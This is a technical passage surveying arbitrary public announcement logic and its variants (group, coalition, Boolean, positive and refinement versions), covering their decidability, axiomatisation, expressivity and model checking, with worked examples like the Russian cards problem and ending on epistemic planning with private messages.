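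An older proof system from the same work is still correct. It uses a rule with infinitely many premises: if φ holds after χ is announced, for every epistemic formula χ, then □φ holds. *A simple proof of the completeness of APAL* (Balbiani and van Ditmarsch, 2014) gives a shorter proof that this system yields every valid formula. A program cannot use the rule as it stands, because it would first have to prove infinitely many premises.

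*Positive Announcements* (2018) says it is unknown whether a system with only finite rules exists. Baltag, Özgün and Vargas Sandoval, in *Arbitrary Public Announcement Logic with Memory*, say it is still open whether APAL has any recursive axiomatisation, meaning one that a program can work with. The claim of co-RE-completeness therefore lacks a proof. The tiling argument shows that APAL is at least as hard as the question about tiles, but APAL may be harder.

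Adding common knowledge makes the problem harder. *Satisfiability of Arbitrary Public Announcement Logic with Common Knowledge is Σ^1_1-hard* (2023) proves that no program can list all the satisfiable formulas of that logic, or all the valid ones.

### Why searching finite epistemic models fails

A program could still search directly, checking all epistemic models with one world, then all those with two, and so on. For epistemic logic and PAL, this search finds a model of every satisfiable formula, because each such formula is true in some finite epistemic model (the finite model property).

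Van Ditmarsch, French and Galimullin (2021), in *No Finite Model Property for Logics of Quantified Announcements*, prove that APAL does not have it. They give a formula that is satisfiable, but only in infinite epistemic models. It describes two kinds of world, called root and stem, which Bill cannot tell apart. Apart from some conditions that keep the structure in place, the formula requires three things:

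- Bill considers both kinds possible.
- In every stem world, some announcement would leave Bill certain that he is in a stem world.
- In every root world, no announcement would leave Bill certain that he is in a root world.

The infinite epistemic model has one root world, infinitely many stem worlds numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and infinitely many facts. For each number i, there is a sentence that is true in stem worlds 1 to i and false in the root world and all later stem worlds. Announcing this sentence in stem world i deletes the root world.

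Any announcement mentions only finitely many facts. Stem worlds with high enough numbers agree with the root on everything that can be expressed with those facts, so they survive whenever the root does. In the root world, Bill therefore always considers a stem world possible, and all three requirements hold.

Suppose there were only finitely many worlds, k of them stem worlds. For each stem world, some announcement is true there and false in every root world. Call these announcements ψ1, ψ2, …, ψk. In a root world, somebody could announce "none of ψ1, ψ2, …, ψk is true". This would delete every stem world and keep every root world, so Bill would become certain that he is in a root world, which the formula rules out. With infinitely many stem worlds, the same announcement would have to be infinitely long.

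The formula must also distinguish root worlds from stem worlds in a way that no announcement can express. If an epistemic formula were true in exactly the stem worlds, announcing its negation in a root world would delete every stem world. The distinction therefore uses □, which announcements may not contain. In a root world, no announcement can separate certain worlds that Anne considers possible, while in a stem world some announcement can.

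A similar formula, in which all the agents make a joint announcement, works for GAL and CAL, so these logics also lack the finite model property.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues were unsure whether the tiling proof could also show that some satisfiable formulas are true only in infinite epistemic models, but it seems to do so indirectly. If every satisfiable formula were true in some finite model, a program could confirm that a formula is satisfiable by searching for such a model, since model checking for APAL always ends on a finite model. The program could then also confirm, for every set of tiles that covers the quarter-plane, that it does so, which no program can do. Their own proof is more informative because it produces a specific formula and shows why finitely many worlds are not enough.

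The result also rules out one way of settling whether APAL has a finitary axiomatisation. A logic with both a finitary axiomatisation and the finite model property is decidable, because one program can list the valid formulas while another searches for finite epistemic models that refute a given formula. If APAL had the finite model property, its undecidability would prove that it has no finitary axiomatisation. APAL lacks that property, so the question remains open.

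## Announcements by the agents themselves: what a group can make known

In APAL, ◇ covers every true announcement, including ones that nobody in the situation knows enough to make. The friend who has read both letters can say "if Anne got her job, Bill got his". Anne then learns that q is true, without Bill knowing that she has found out. Anne cannot make this announcement herself, because she hasn't seen Bill's letter. Bill can, but he knows it is true only because he got his job, so from him it amounts to "I got my job". Group announcement logic (GAL) and coalition announcement logic (CAL) cover only what the agents themselves can honestly say.

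### What Anne and Bill can say

GAL adds the formula ⟨G⟩φ, which means that the agents in group G can simultaneously each announce something they know so that φ holds afterwards. A joint announcement by Anne and Bill has the form "K_a ψ and K_b χ", where ψ and χ are epistemic formulas. [G]φ means that φ holds after every joint announcement by G.

When Anne cannot tell two worlds apart, she knows the same things in both, so her announcement keeps both or deletes both. If *both* is the actual world, she can only reveal her letter or say nothing new, and the same is true of Bill. This gives four possible results:

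| Anne | Bill | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| says nothing new | says nothing new | all four |
| "I got my job" | says nothing new | *both*, *only p* |
| says nothing new | "I got my job" | *both*, *only q* |
| "I got my job" | "I got my job" | *both* |

The friend's announcement, "if Anne got her job, Bill got his", deletes the state *only p* and no other. No row of the table has that result. So ◇(K_a q and ¬K_b K_a q) is true here, but ⟨{a,b}⟩(K_a q and ¬K_b K_a q) is false.

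In CAL, the agents outside the group may speak too. The formula ⟨[G]⟩φ means that G has a joint announcement after which φ holds, whatever the other agents say at the same time. Like the members of G, the other agents can announce only what they know, and they may say nothing new.

Suppose Anne wants Bill to know that she got her job (p), but doesn't want to learn yet that he got his (q). Her goal is "K_b p and ¬K_a q". If Bill stays silent, she reaches it by saying "I got my job", so the GAL formula with ⟨{a}⟩ is true. But Bill may say "I got mine" at the same moment, and then she knows q, so the CAL formula with ⟨[{a}]⟩ is false. If she only wants Bill to know p, she can guarantee it, because nothing Bill says can make him lose that knowledge.

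### One announcement for a whole conversation

Anne and Bill can achieve with a single joint announcement anything they can achieve through a series of announcements. In symbols, ⟨G⟩⟨G⟩φ implies ⟨G⟩φ. This is not obvious, because a later announcement can depend on an earlier one. In the five-hand solution to the Russian cards problem, Bill doesn't know that Cath holds 6 until Anne has read out her list, and only then does he announce it.

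But he knows from the start that if Anne's hand is on that list, Cath holds 6, because his own cards rule out every listed hand except 012. If he says this while Anne reads out the list, the same three deals remain possible as after the two-step exchange.

The general argument uses the reduction axiom for knowledge. If ψ is true, Bill knows χ after the announcement of ψ exactly when he already knows [ψ]χ. He can therefore announce [ψ]χ at the start, and the other reduction axioms turn it into an epistemic formula. Repeating this step reduces a conversation of any length to one round. The argument also covers conversations where people take turns, because a listener can be treated as announcing something trivial.

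For this to work in practice, Bill would have to know in advance which list Anne will read out. ⟨G⟩φ means only that a suitable combination of announcements exists.

### Knowing that some announcement works, and knowing which one

Suppose Anne got her job (p) and wants Bill to know this if he got his own (q), but not if he was rejected. Her goal φ is "Bill knows p exactly if q is true". She doesn't know whether Bill got his job, so she considers two states possible, *both* and *only p*.

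| | If the world is *both* | If the world is *only p* |
|---|---|---|
| Anne says nothing new | fails | works |
| Anne says "I got my job" | works | fails |

In each world, one of Anne's two options works, so she knows that some announcement of hers would reach the goal (K_a⟨{a}⟩φ is true). But neither option works in both worlds, so she doesn't know which to choose.

Anne might try saying "if you got your job, I got mine". This would work in both worlds if the friend said it, because it deletes only the world *only q*. Bill would then learn p if he got his job and learn nothing if he didn't. It doesn't work when Anne says it, because she couldn't have known it was true if she had been rejected. Bill can work this out, so he learns p whether or not he got his job.

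Philosophers call the weaker kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the stronger kind *de re*. In *Epistemic Skills*, Liang and Wáng (2025) associate them with "knowing that" and "knowing how". For a single speaker, GAL can express the stronger kind as ⟨{a}⟩K_a φ, because Anne's own announcement never deletes a world she considers possible. If she knows φ afterwards, the announcement would have worked in all of those worlds. This formula is false in the example.

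A program that chooses what Anne should say must therefore look for an announcement that makes K_a φ true, testing each candidate in every world that Anne cannot rule out. If it looks only for one that makes φ true in *both*, it will pick "I got my job", a choice that depends on Bill's letter, which Anne hasn't read.

Two speakers can also fail to coordinate. Suppose the goal is for exactly one of them to learn what was in the other's letter. Anne can reveal hers while Bill stays silent, or the other way round. Each plan works in all four worlds, so it is common knowledge that the group can reach the goal. But if each picks a plan alone, both may speak or both may stay silent.

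### A safe protocol as a formula

These distinctions matter when specifying a secure exchange. In the Russian cards problem, let *informed* mean that Anne and Bill know each other's hands, and let *ignorant* again mean that Cath does not know who holds any card but her own. The formula ⟨{a,b}⟩(*informed* and *ignorant*) is too weak, because it holds even for the exchange where Anne says "I hold 012 or none of 0, 1 and 2" and Bill answers in the same way. That exchange reveals every card once Cath considers that Anne would avoid any announcement that might inform her.

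A better specification adds common knowledge to GAL. Let C mean common knowledge among all three players and C_ab common knowledge between Anne and Bill. A safe exchange of two announcements exists if this formula is true:

⟨{a}⟩( C *ignorant* and K_a⟨{b}⟩( C *ignorant* and C_ab *informed* ) )

Anne can make an announcement after which Cath's ignorance is common knowledge and Anne knows that Bill has a reply that safely completes the exchange. Bill also knows which reply to give, because he knows whatever is common knowledge after it. Anne's five-hand list and Bill's reply "Cath holds 6" make the formula true.

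The two turns have to be separate because a single ⟨{a,b}⟩ would describe only the final result. The formula would then accept an opening announcement that was unsafe in some other deal, as long as Bill's reply ruled out that deal.

### Why the restriction does not make the problem decidable

If Anne is the only agent, nothing she says can delete a world she considers possible, so ⟨{a}⟩φ is equivalent to φ and a program can drop the quantifier. With two or more agents, satisfiability for GAL and CAL is undecidable, as it is for APAL. GAL and CAL allow fewer ways to delete worlds than APAL does, but the announcements can still have any modal depth, and the tiling proof relies on this.

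The APAL proof has to change because it uses announcements that delete some ♥ centres and keep the edges of the same squares, and neither agent in the grid can make such an announcement. The square agent cannot tell the five worlds of a square apart, so it can only delete whole squares. The edge agent can delete pairs of touching edges, or all the centres at once.

We can rewrite the conditions for these coarser deletions. Let χ again describe the starting centre up to some depth. The square agent always knows what it considers possible, so it knows whether the statement "if my square has a ♥ centre, that centre fits χ" is true. Announcing this statement deletes every ♥ square whose centre doesn't fit χ.

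In the APAL version, a walk right, up, left and down had to end in a square that still had its ♥ centre. The new condition requires that, after every announcement, the edge agent still considers a ♥ square possible when the walk reaches its last edge. In a real grid both conditions hold because the last step leads back to the starting square. If the last step led only to ♥ squares that differ from the starting one at some depth, an announcement could delete them all and the new condition would fail.

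If the conditions cover joint announcements by both agents, the same formula works for CAL. No agent is left outside the group to make an announcement, so the GAL and CAL quantifiers mean the same thing.

Such rewriting is easy to get wrong. Asami found an error in this part of the 2016 proof and described it in the research report *A Note on the Undecidability of Quantified Announcements* (2019). The 2024 correction did not change the theorem.

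### Finding a winning announcement

If the program has a finite epistemic model, it can list everything the agents could say. In *Model Checking for Coalition Announcement Logic*, Galimullin, Alechina and van Ditmarsch use an example with two bidders who each have 5, 10 or 15 pounds and don't know how much the other has. Suppose Anne has 15 and Bill has 5. Anne wants Bill to learn that she has at least 10, without learning the exact amount.

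There are nine worlds, so an arbitrary announcement could leave any of the 2^8 = 256 sets that include the actual one. But each bidder's own money sorts the worlds into three groups, and their announcement must keep the whole group containing the actual world, so each bidder has only 2^2 = 4 possible announcements. The program tests each of Anne's announcements against all four of Bill's and finds that "I have 10 or 15" works whatever he says.

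An agent with k groups of worlds has up to 2^(k−1) possible announcements, so the search can take exponential time, though it needs only polynomial memory. Galimullin and colleagues prove that model checking for CAL is PSPACE-complete, as it is for APAL and GAL. The hardness proof uses an agent who can tell all the worlds apart. She can make any true announcement, so limiting announcements to what she knows makes no difference.

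When the answer is "yes", the program can also return the announcement it found. The open-source checker MCCAL does this for both GAL and CAL.

The search is much easier if the goal is a positive formula, one in which only plain facts are negated, because no announcement can make a true positive formula false. The group therefore does best by announcing everything it knows, and the other agents interfere most by saying nothing. Galimullin and colleagues show that model checking takes polynomial time if every coalition quantifier applies to a positive goal. This result doesn't cover goals that require keeping a secret, such as "Bill does not know the exact amount", because they are not positive.

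### What each logic can express

For APAL, GAL and CAL, the question is whether every formula of one has an equivalent in another. Alechina, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2022), in *The expressivity of quantified group announcements*, settled several of the comparisons that were open in 2016:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Can GAL express everything in APAL? | No, already known |
| Can CAL express everything in APAL? | No |
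| Can APAL express everything in GAL? | No |
| Can CAL express everything in GAL? | No |
| Can GAL express everything in CAL? | Open |

The job example, which showed that APAL cannot be rewritten into epistemic logic, also shows that CAL cannot express everything APAL can. The formula ◇(K_a q and ¬K_b K_a q) is true in the world *both* when there are four worlds, and false there once Anne has revealed her letter. A CAL formula that does not mention p has the same truth value in the two situations, because all Anne can do with her letter is reveal it. As before, for any proposed CAL equivalent, we can choose the letter to be about a fact that the proposed formula does not mention.

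Alechina and colleagues need infinitely many epistemic models to show that CAL cannot express everything GAL can. If there were only finitely many models, all finite, a formula could list the relevant announcements instead of using a quantifier. Their models are chains of worlds, similar to the chain of lost emails, with one recognisable end. A single GAL formula can express whether that end lies in the direction of Anne's line or Bill's for chains of any length, but no CAL formula can.

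Alechina and colleagues show that CAL can't be translated into GAL just by replacing "whatever the others say at the same time" with "whatever the others say next". A slightly simplified version of their example has six worlds, and the actual one is world 3. The fact p is true in worlds 1, 3 and 5.

- Anne can tell world 6 from the others, but cannot tell worlds 1 to 5 apart.
- Bill cannot tell 1 from 2, or 4 from 5.
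- Cath cannot tell 5 from 6.

Bill and Cath want Anne to consider it possible that Bill knows p is false, and also possible that he is unsure about p. They can do this by deleting world 1 and keeping world 5, because Bill then knows in world 2 that p is false but is still unsure in world 4. Cath can bring this about by ruling out the case where p is true, she knows it and Bill is unsure. Her announcement deletes only world 1, because she doesn't know p in world 5, and it works whatever Anne says at the same time.

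But if Anne speaks first and says "Bill does not know that p is false", her announcement deletes world 6. Cath then knows p in world 5 too, so worlds 1 and 5 now satisfy the same formulas. Any later announcement keeps both or deletes both, and Bill and Cath can no longer reach their goal.

The difference between worlds 1 and 5 would remain if agents could talk about what was true before Anne spoke. Alechina and colleagues show that in versions of GAL and CAL with this kind of memory, GAL can express everything CAL can.

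### An axiomatisation of CAL

A CAL formula combines two quantifiers, because the group needs an announcement that works against every possible reply. This makes it harder to find axioms and rules that yield all the valid formulas. Galimullin and Alechina (2018) had to correct their completeness proof for a logic with both group and coalition announcements, because the proof did not account for every reply to the chosen announcement.

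The corrected version of *Coalition and Group Announcement Logic* (2018) adds a quantifier for what a group can achieve when somebody announces a given sentence at the same time. The proof can then fix the coalition's announcement and consider the replies separately. The resulting logic has a complete axiomatisation, but it is not known whether the original combination, without this quantifier, has one. *To Be Announced* (van Ditmarsch 2020), a survey of logics that quantify over announcements, reports that no axiomatisation is known for coalition announcement logic with only its own quantifiers.

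## Limiting or extending the announcements: which versions a program can decide

Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and French (2024) attribute the undecidability of APAL, GAL and CAL to quantifying over everything a language can express, not to anything special about shared knowledge. They call the result disappointing for anyone who hoped to find secure protocols automatically. Other versions of APAL help check this explanation, because each changes what ◇ and □ cover or which epistemic models are allowed. The table shows the results for two or more agents.

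| What ◇ covers | A sentence it leaves out | Can a program decide satisfiability? |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about plain facts | "Anne knows q" | Yes |
| Positive statements | "I don't know whether I am muddy" | Announced in 2018, listed as open in 2020 |
| Statements about chosen facts, such as q alone | "If Anne got her job, Bill got his" | No |
| Statements that imply a given one, such as "at least one of you got the job" | "If Anne got her job, Bill got his" | No |
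| Everything, with memory of the starting situation | None | Unknown in 2020 |
| Everything, where small programs generate the agents' uncertainty | None | Yes |
| Every informative event, private ones included | None | Yes |

Each "yes" is a theorem. There seems to be no published software that decides satisfiability for any of these versions.

### Why one agent is always easy

With a single agent, satisfiability is decidable for APAL, GAL and CAL. This fits the diagnosis, because announcements then have only a limited number of effects that matter to a formula. If the formula mentions two facts, their truth values can combine in four ways, one of which is the actual one. An announcement affects the formula only by changing which of the other three the agent still considers possible. So □ covers at most eight cases, however many sentences the language contains.

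The language is this small only because nested operators collapse when an agent always knows what she knows and what she doesn't. Logicians also study more general structures, in which agents can be mistaken or unaware of their own state of mind. Van Ditmarsch's 2020 survey reports that APAL can express more than epistemic logic on these structures, even with one agent. The easy case therefore depends on special properties of knowledge, though the undecidability proof may not.

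### Announcing only facts

*Quantifying over Boolean announcements* limits ◇ and □ to Boolean sentences, which combine plain facts with "and", "or" and "not". This limit applies only to unspecified announcements, so a formula can still contain a specific announcement about knowledge, such as "nobody knows".

In many applications, limiting announcements to Boolean sentences loses nothing. The worlds in the Russian cards problem differ in who holds which cards, so any list of hands that Anne reads out is a Boolean sentence. The friend's announcement "if Anne got her job, Bill got his" is also Boolean.

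The limit matters when worlds with the same facts differ in what the agents know. In the following chain, "yes" marks the worlds where Bill got his job (q), and the actual world is in brackets:

```
no ─Anne─ [yes] ─Bill─ yes ─Anne─ no ─Bill─ no ─Anne─ yes ─Bill─ yes ─Anne─ yes
```

Anne knows q only in the last two worlds, so a long enough epistemic formula can pick out any world by its distance from that end. An epistemic announcement could therefore keep only the second, third and fourth worlds. Anne would then know q, but Bill wouldn't know that she does, because he would still consider the third world possible, and she doesn't know q there. A Boolean announcement can only convey q or add no information. Announcing q leaves only worlds where Anne knows q, so Bill knows that she does.

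If the chain is long enough, no formula of a given modal depth can detect its far end, even with Boolean quantifiers. The survey uses such chains to show that the Boolean version cannot express everything APAL can. As of 2020, it was still an open question whether APAL can express everything the Boolean version can.

The same limitation undermines the tiling proof. Suppose two worlds agree on every epistemic formula up to depth n. A Boolean announcement keeps both or deletes both, and does the same with each pair of matching neighbours, so the two worlds still agree to depth n afterwards. In APAL, a deeper announcement might delete one and keep the other. The tiling proof relies on such announcements to require that a walk around four squares ends in a square that matches the first to every depth. With Boolean announcements, this condition compares only the facts at the centres of the two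 squares, not their surroundings.

The failure of one undecidability proof does not make a problem decidable, but *Satisfiability of Quantified Boolean announcements* (van Ditmarsch, French and Galimullin, 2022) proves that this one is. The paper first shows that a program cannot just search finite epistemic models. Its argument is a simpler version of the one about root and stem worlds. For APAL, the two types of world had to differ in a way that only □ could express, whereas here they can differ in what Anne considers possible, since Boolean announcements cannot mention that.

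The program therefore searches for finite descriptions of epistemic models that may be infinite. Working up through the nested □ operators, Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that every satisfiable formula has a model with a description of bounded size. The bound guarantees that the search ends, but how fast it could run seems to be unsettled.

### Why a new fact can stand for any announcement, and what memory adds

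The proof rule that failed for APAL, in which a new fact p stands for an arbitrary announcement, is sound when announcements must be Boolean. Any epistemic model can be given a new fact for each Boolean sentence, true in exactly the same worlds as the sentence. These facts don't let speakers announce anything new, because every Boolean sentence about them translates into one about the old facts. So all □ formulas keep their truth values, and each possible announcement now has a single fact equivalent to it. Because the rule is sound, a program can list all the valid formulas.

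For APAL, some of the new facts would have to copy sentences about knowledge, such as "Bill does not know p". An announcement can change what Bill knows but not the facts, so the copy still records what Bill did not know earlier. A speaker can then use the copy to say something that was impossible to say before.

APAL with memory gives speakers this ability from the start. It keeps the original epistemic model alongside the current one, so formulas can express what was true at the beginning. The survey illustrates the difference with three worlds. p is false in the first and true in the other two. Bill cannot tell the first world from the second, and Anne cannot tell the second from the third. Once somebody announces p, only the second and third worlds remain, and no ordinary formula distinguishes them. With memory, "Bill did not know p at the start" is true in the second world and false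 in the third.

In this version a rule that uses a new fact is sound again, so the valid formulas can be listed. However, a specific announcement [θ] may no longer contain ◇ or □. Whether satisfiability is decidable was unknown in 2020. This version shows that APAL's lack of a known finite set of rules and its undecidability can have separate causes.

### Announcing no ignorance

Positive sentences apply "not" only to plain facts. *Positive Announcements* argues that many protocols need only positive sentences. An agent can prove she knows something by showing a message she received, but proving she does not know something is harder because it requires ruling out private channels. Confirmations in internet protocols and the public statements of the dining cryptographers are both positive.

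In the chain of lost emails, p is false in world 0, and from world 1 onwards the agents know at least as much in each world as in the earlier ones. A positive announcement that keeps world 2 must therefore keep every later world too. For example, a speaker can announce "Bill knows that Anne knows p", which is true from world 3 onwards, but not its negation, which would keep only worlds 0 to 2. On finite epistemic models, this is the only limit on positive announcements. If a set contains, along with each of its worlds, all the worlds with the same facts where the agents know at least as much, then some positive sentence is true in exactly the worlds of that set.

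In the muddy children puzzle, "I don't know" is not a positive sentence. But somebody who can see all the foreheads could announce "at least two of you are muddy" in place of the first round of answers. That sentence is Boolean and deletes the same worlds.

Two successive positive announcements can have an effect that no single positive announcement has, whereas in APAL one announcement can always replace two. Suppose Bill says "I know p", and Anne replies "then I know q". A single announcement with the same effect would have to include "Anne knows that if Bill knows p, then q is true." That sentence can become false when Bill learns more, because Anne may consider a world possible where q is false and Bill doesn't know p, and somebody could then tell him p. True positive sentences stay true after any announcement, so no positive sentence is equivalent to it.

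*Positive Announcements* reports that satisfiability is decidable and leaves the proof to a companion paper. Two years later, van Ditmarsch's survey described this result as work in progress and listed the question among the open problems. Model checking is PSPACE-complete, as it is for APAL, so the restriction does not lower its complexity. The logic and APAL can each express things that the other cannot.

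### Fewer topics, but no limit on depth

*Almost APAL* (van Ditmarsch, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies another kind of restriction, in which ◇ covers only announcements about certain facts. In one version these are a chosen set, and in another they are the facts that appear in the formula after ◇.

The second of these has the odd consequence that adding a false alternative to a goal can make the goal achievable. In the job example, suppose that only Bill got his job and the goal is "Anne knows q and Bill does not know that she does". The goal mentions only q, so speakers may talk only about q, and no such announcement achieves it. If the goal is weakened by adding "or Anne got her job", speakers may also talk about p, even though the addition is false and no announcement can make it true. The friend can now say "at least one of you got the job", which tells Anne that q is true without letting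 Bill know that she has learned it.

A third version has one quantifier for the announcements that imply a given sentence and another for those that the sentence implies. If the sentence is "at least one of you got the job", the first quantifier allows "both of you did" but excludes "if Anne got her job, Bill got his", which would be true even if neither got a job. If the given sentence is trivially true, the first quantifier covers everything that ◇ covers in APAL.

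Satisfiability is undecidable for all three versions, by nearly the same argument as for APAL. The announcements in the tiling proof only mention colours, suits and positions that already appear in the formula, but the proof relies on nesting knowledge operators around them to any depth. Limiting which facts announcements can mention still allows this nesting. The Boolean version is decidable because its announcements can't contain knowledge operators.

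Tim French has suggested limiting ◇ to announcements of some fixed depth n, which would show at what depth the logic becomes undecidable. The survey reports no known work on this beyond the Boolean case (depth 0), so the first unexplored step is depth 1, which allows announcements such as "Anne does not know q".

### Uncertainty that comes from small programs

Charrier and Schwarzentruber restrict the epistemic models instead of the announcements. Each knowledge operator contains a small program that turns the current world into the worlds the agent considers possible. For a child in the muddy children puzzle, the program is "either clean my forehead or put mud on it". A program can set facts to true or false, test them, run one step after another and choose freely between steps.

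Worlds are now combinations of facts, and only the facts in the formula matter, so n facts give 2^n initial worlds. Any set of these worlds corresponds to a Boolean sentence, so speakers can remove any of the worlds, and the depth of the announcements no longer matters.

In ordinary APAL, a program that tests satisfiability must find the agents' uncertainty as well as the facts and the announcements. In this version, the formula already specifies the uncertainty, so the program only has to find which facts are true, and satisfiability reduces to model checking. Both problems are complete for AEXPpol, a class between exponential time and exponential memory.

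This gain requires giving up some generality. Two worlds with identical facts can no longer differ in what the agents know. To model the earlier example of Bob's face-down card, we would have to add the fact "Ann peeked" and write it into the programs. The formula also has to specify every agent's uncertainty in advance, so it cannot express whether an announcement works for some possible pattern of ignorance. Charrier and Schwarzentruber demonstrate the approach with agents that are cameras in a two-dimensional plane, where it is natural to write down what each agent can see.

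### Why it helps to allow private events

Refinement modal logic is decidable, even though its ◇ covers all events that only add information, not just public announcements. These events include whispers, and letters that Bill may or may not have seen Anne open.

A refinement of an epistemic model is made by copying worlds, in a way that no formula can detect, and then deleting parts of the result. The deletions can differ between copies of the same world. This lets the logic represent a whisper, since Anne has heard it in one copy but not in another, and Bill cannot tell the copies apart.

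In APAL, no epistemic formula expresses that some announcement can make "Anne knows q and Bill does not know that she does" true, since this can depend on facts that don't appear in the formula. If private events are allowed, the formula "q is true and Bill does not already know that Anne knows q" expresses that some event can make it true. When this formula holds, somebody can whisper q to Anne so that Bill cannot tell whether it happened. Otherwise no informative event can help, because q is false or Bill would still know that Anne knows q.

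A program can remove every such quantifier in this way. It starts with the innermost one and moves it further into its goal until it disappears. Suppose the goal is for Anne to know ψ while considering φ1 and φ2 possible. For the general structures, this splits into two separate questions:

1. Does Anne consider a world possible where some event would make φ1 and ψ true?
2. Does she consider a world possible where some event would make φ2 and ψ true?

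Each question is about a shorter formula. The process ends at plain facts, which informative events never change. The questions can be answered separately because the events in the two worlds can differ. A public announcement would have to work in both worlds and in every other world that Anne and Bill consider possible.

The splitting rule needs a correction for knowledge. Anne may consider possible one world in which an event would teach her p, and another in which an event would leave her not knowing p. But no event can make her consider it possible both that she knows p and that she doesn't, because she always knows whether she knows p. The survey describes corrected rules, which still remove every quantifier.

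These results show that quantifying over language does not by itself make satisfiability undecidable. One equivalent form of the quantifier ranges over events whose conditions can be epistemic formulas of any depth, and satisfiability is still decidable. The tiling proof therefore also depends on every deletion being public, so that it affects all the agents in the same way.

Allowing partly private events is not enough to make satisfiability decidable. *Arbitrary Arrow Update Logic with Common Knowledge is neither RE nor co-RE* (Kuijer 2017) gives the example of a player who picks up her card in front of an opponent. The opponent does not learn which card it is, but it is common knowledge that she now knows. Satisfiability is undecidable if the quantifier covers only events of this type, where everyone knows who learns what under which conditions. It becomes decidable if the quantifier also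 covers events that leave agents unsure what the others have learned.

At least for the general structures, a program can even construct the event. Given a goal, it can produce a single plan, possibly with several branches, that achieves the goal wherever some event would. A single public announcement cannot always do this. For Anne to learn whether p is true, for example, somebody has to announce p in the worlds where it is true and its negation in the others.

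The drawback is that the quantifier adds nothing to what epistemic logic can express, though removing it from a formula may take very long. For one agent in the general structures, satisfiability is in AEXPpol. For several agents, van Ditmarsch's survey reports a conjecture that the problem is non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2^(2^(2^n)), bounds the running time. Decidability also depends on the freedom to invent any event, which a planner with a fixed list of actions does not have.

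### Adding common knowledge or repetition

PAL with common knowledge is decidable. APAL without common knowledge is undecidable, but a program might still be able to list all its valid formulas. First-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, is also undecidable, yet a finite set of rules generates all its valid formulas.

*Satisfiability of Arbitrary Public Announcement Logic with Common Knowledge is Σ^1_1-hard* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2023) shows that no program can decide whether a formula of this combined logic is satisfiable. The proof uses the recurring tiling problem, which asks whether a set of tiles can cover the quarter-plane with one special tile appearing infinitely often in the first column. In the ordinary tiling problem, a program can confirm a "no" by finding a finite square that the tiles cannot cover. In the recurring problem, the answer can be "no" even if the tiles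 can cover every finite square, because the special tile may not be able to recur forever. The recurring problem is complete for the class Σ¹₁, which contains questions about whether there is an infinite object that meets conditions on all of its infinitely many parts.

APAL's own tiling proof cannot handle this version. It assembles a tiling from larger and larger patches, and the special tile can be missing from the result if larger patches contain it only further and further up. Galimullin and Kuijer use three agents: one who cannot tell apart the parts of a square, one who confuses edges that touch vertically and one who confuses edges that touch horizontally. Common knowledge makes the □ conditions hold at every world reachable from the start. All the squares that could lie above a given square then agree on every formula, at all depths at once, as do all those to its right. One can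 therefore read a single infinite tiling from the epistemic model, without assembling it from patches.

So no program can list the satisfiable formulas or the valid ones. The same is true of GAL and CAL with common knowledge. Galimullin and Kuijer hope that comparing the two grids will help settle whether plain APAL has a finite set of axioms and rules.

Kuijer had already shown something similar for events like picking up a card, using a grid that records the run of a simple idealised computer. Each row shows the computer's memory one step after the row below it. The formula "If this grid is correct, it is common knowledge that the computer has not stopped" is valid exactly when the computer runs forever. A program that listed the valid formulas would therefore eventually identify every computation that never ends, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows is impossible.

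Letting formulas express "after some number of repetitions of *this* announcement" also makes the logic undecidable, even with one agent on general structures. *Muddy Waters* notes that the resulting logic still had no known axiomatisation in 2025. Repetition of a given announcement together with common knowledge makes satisfiability Σ¹₁-complete, even without ◇. Repeating an arbitrary announcement changes nothing in APAL, since any sequence of announcements amounts to one announcement.

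### Asking only what an agent can come to know

The philosophical question that led to APAL needs ◇ only for statements of the form "some announcement would let Anne know φ". *Logics for Knowability* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2021) therefore studies the logic LK, in which every ◇ must be directly followed by a knowledge operator. LK can express that "Bill got his job and Anne does not know it" is knowable for Bill and unknowable for Anne, but it cannot directly express that some announcement would keep Anne ignorant of q.

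With one agent, LK can express exactly what PAL can. With three or more, satisfiability is undecidable. Tying ◇ to knowledge does little to prevent this, because if a third agent, Cath, can tell all the worlds apart, she knows φ exactly when φ is true. "Some announcement would let Cath know φ" then means the same as ◇φ in APAL.

Liu and colleagues also define two smaller logics. Both drop the separate knowledge operators, and one also drops specific announcements. Both are decidable, but neither can express more than ordinary propositional logic. A plain fact, or any combination of plain facts, is knowable exactly when it is true, because somebody can announce it. In the smaller logic, a program can cross out every "it is knowable that", starting with the innermost, and check what is left with a truth table.

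## Planning with partly private messages: when a sequence of events must be found

In APAL, ◇ ranges over everything a speaker could truthfully announce, and in refinement modal logic it ranges over every possible informative event. A planner can choose only from a finite list of permitted events. Given a starting situation and a goal, it must find a sequence of those events that reaches the goal.

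*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) gives the example of a father who must collect his daughter's birthday present from the post office. Ordinary planning software can find the steps, because going there, picking up the parcel and wrapping it change only physical facts. But if the present is to stay secret, the program must also keep track of what the daughter can notice at each step.

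### Messages that others may have missed

An epistemic action has a finite set of possible events, one of which actually happens, and specifies which of these events each agent cannot tell apart. Each event has a condition, a formula that must be true in a world for the event to occur there. Events may also change facts, as when the father moves the parcel.

Suppose Anne and Bill are waiting to hear about tomorrow's meeting, and let p be "the meeting is off". There are two worlds, *off* and *on*, and neither agent can tell them apart. The meeting is in fact off, and the organiser texts Anne to say so. Bill cannot see Anne's phone, so he doesn't know whether she got a message. This action has two possible events:

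- *text*: Anne receives the message. The condition is p, because the organiser tells the truth.
- *no text*: nothing happens. This can occur in any world.

Anne can tell these events apart and Bill cannot.

The product update rule gives the resulting epistemic model. Its worlds are all the pairs of an old world and an event whose condition is true in that world. An agent cannot tell two pairs apart exactly when she could not tell apart their old worlds and cannot tell apart their events. Each pair keeps the facts of its old world, except those the event changes.

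| New world | Is p true? | Anne also considers possible | Bill also considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *off, text* | yes | nothing else | both other worlds |
| *off, no text* | yes | *on, no text* | both other worlds |
| *on, no text* | no | *off, no text* | both other worlds |

The pair *on, text* is missing because p is false in *on*. In the actual world, *off, text*, Anne knows p, but Bill doesn't, and he cannot tell whether she does. The old world *off* has become two worlds that differ only in what Anne has heard.

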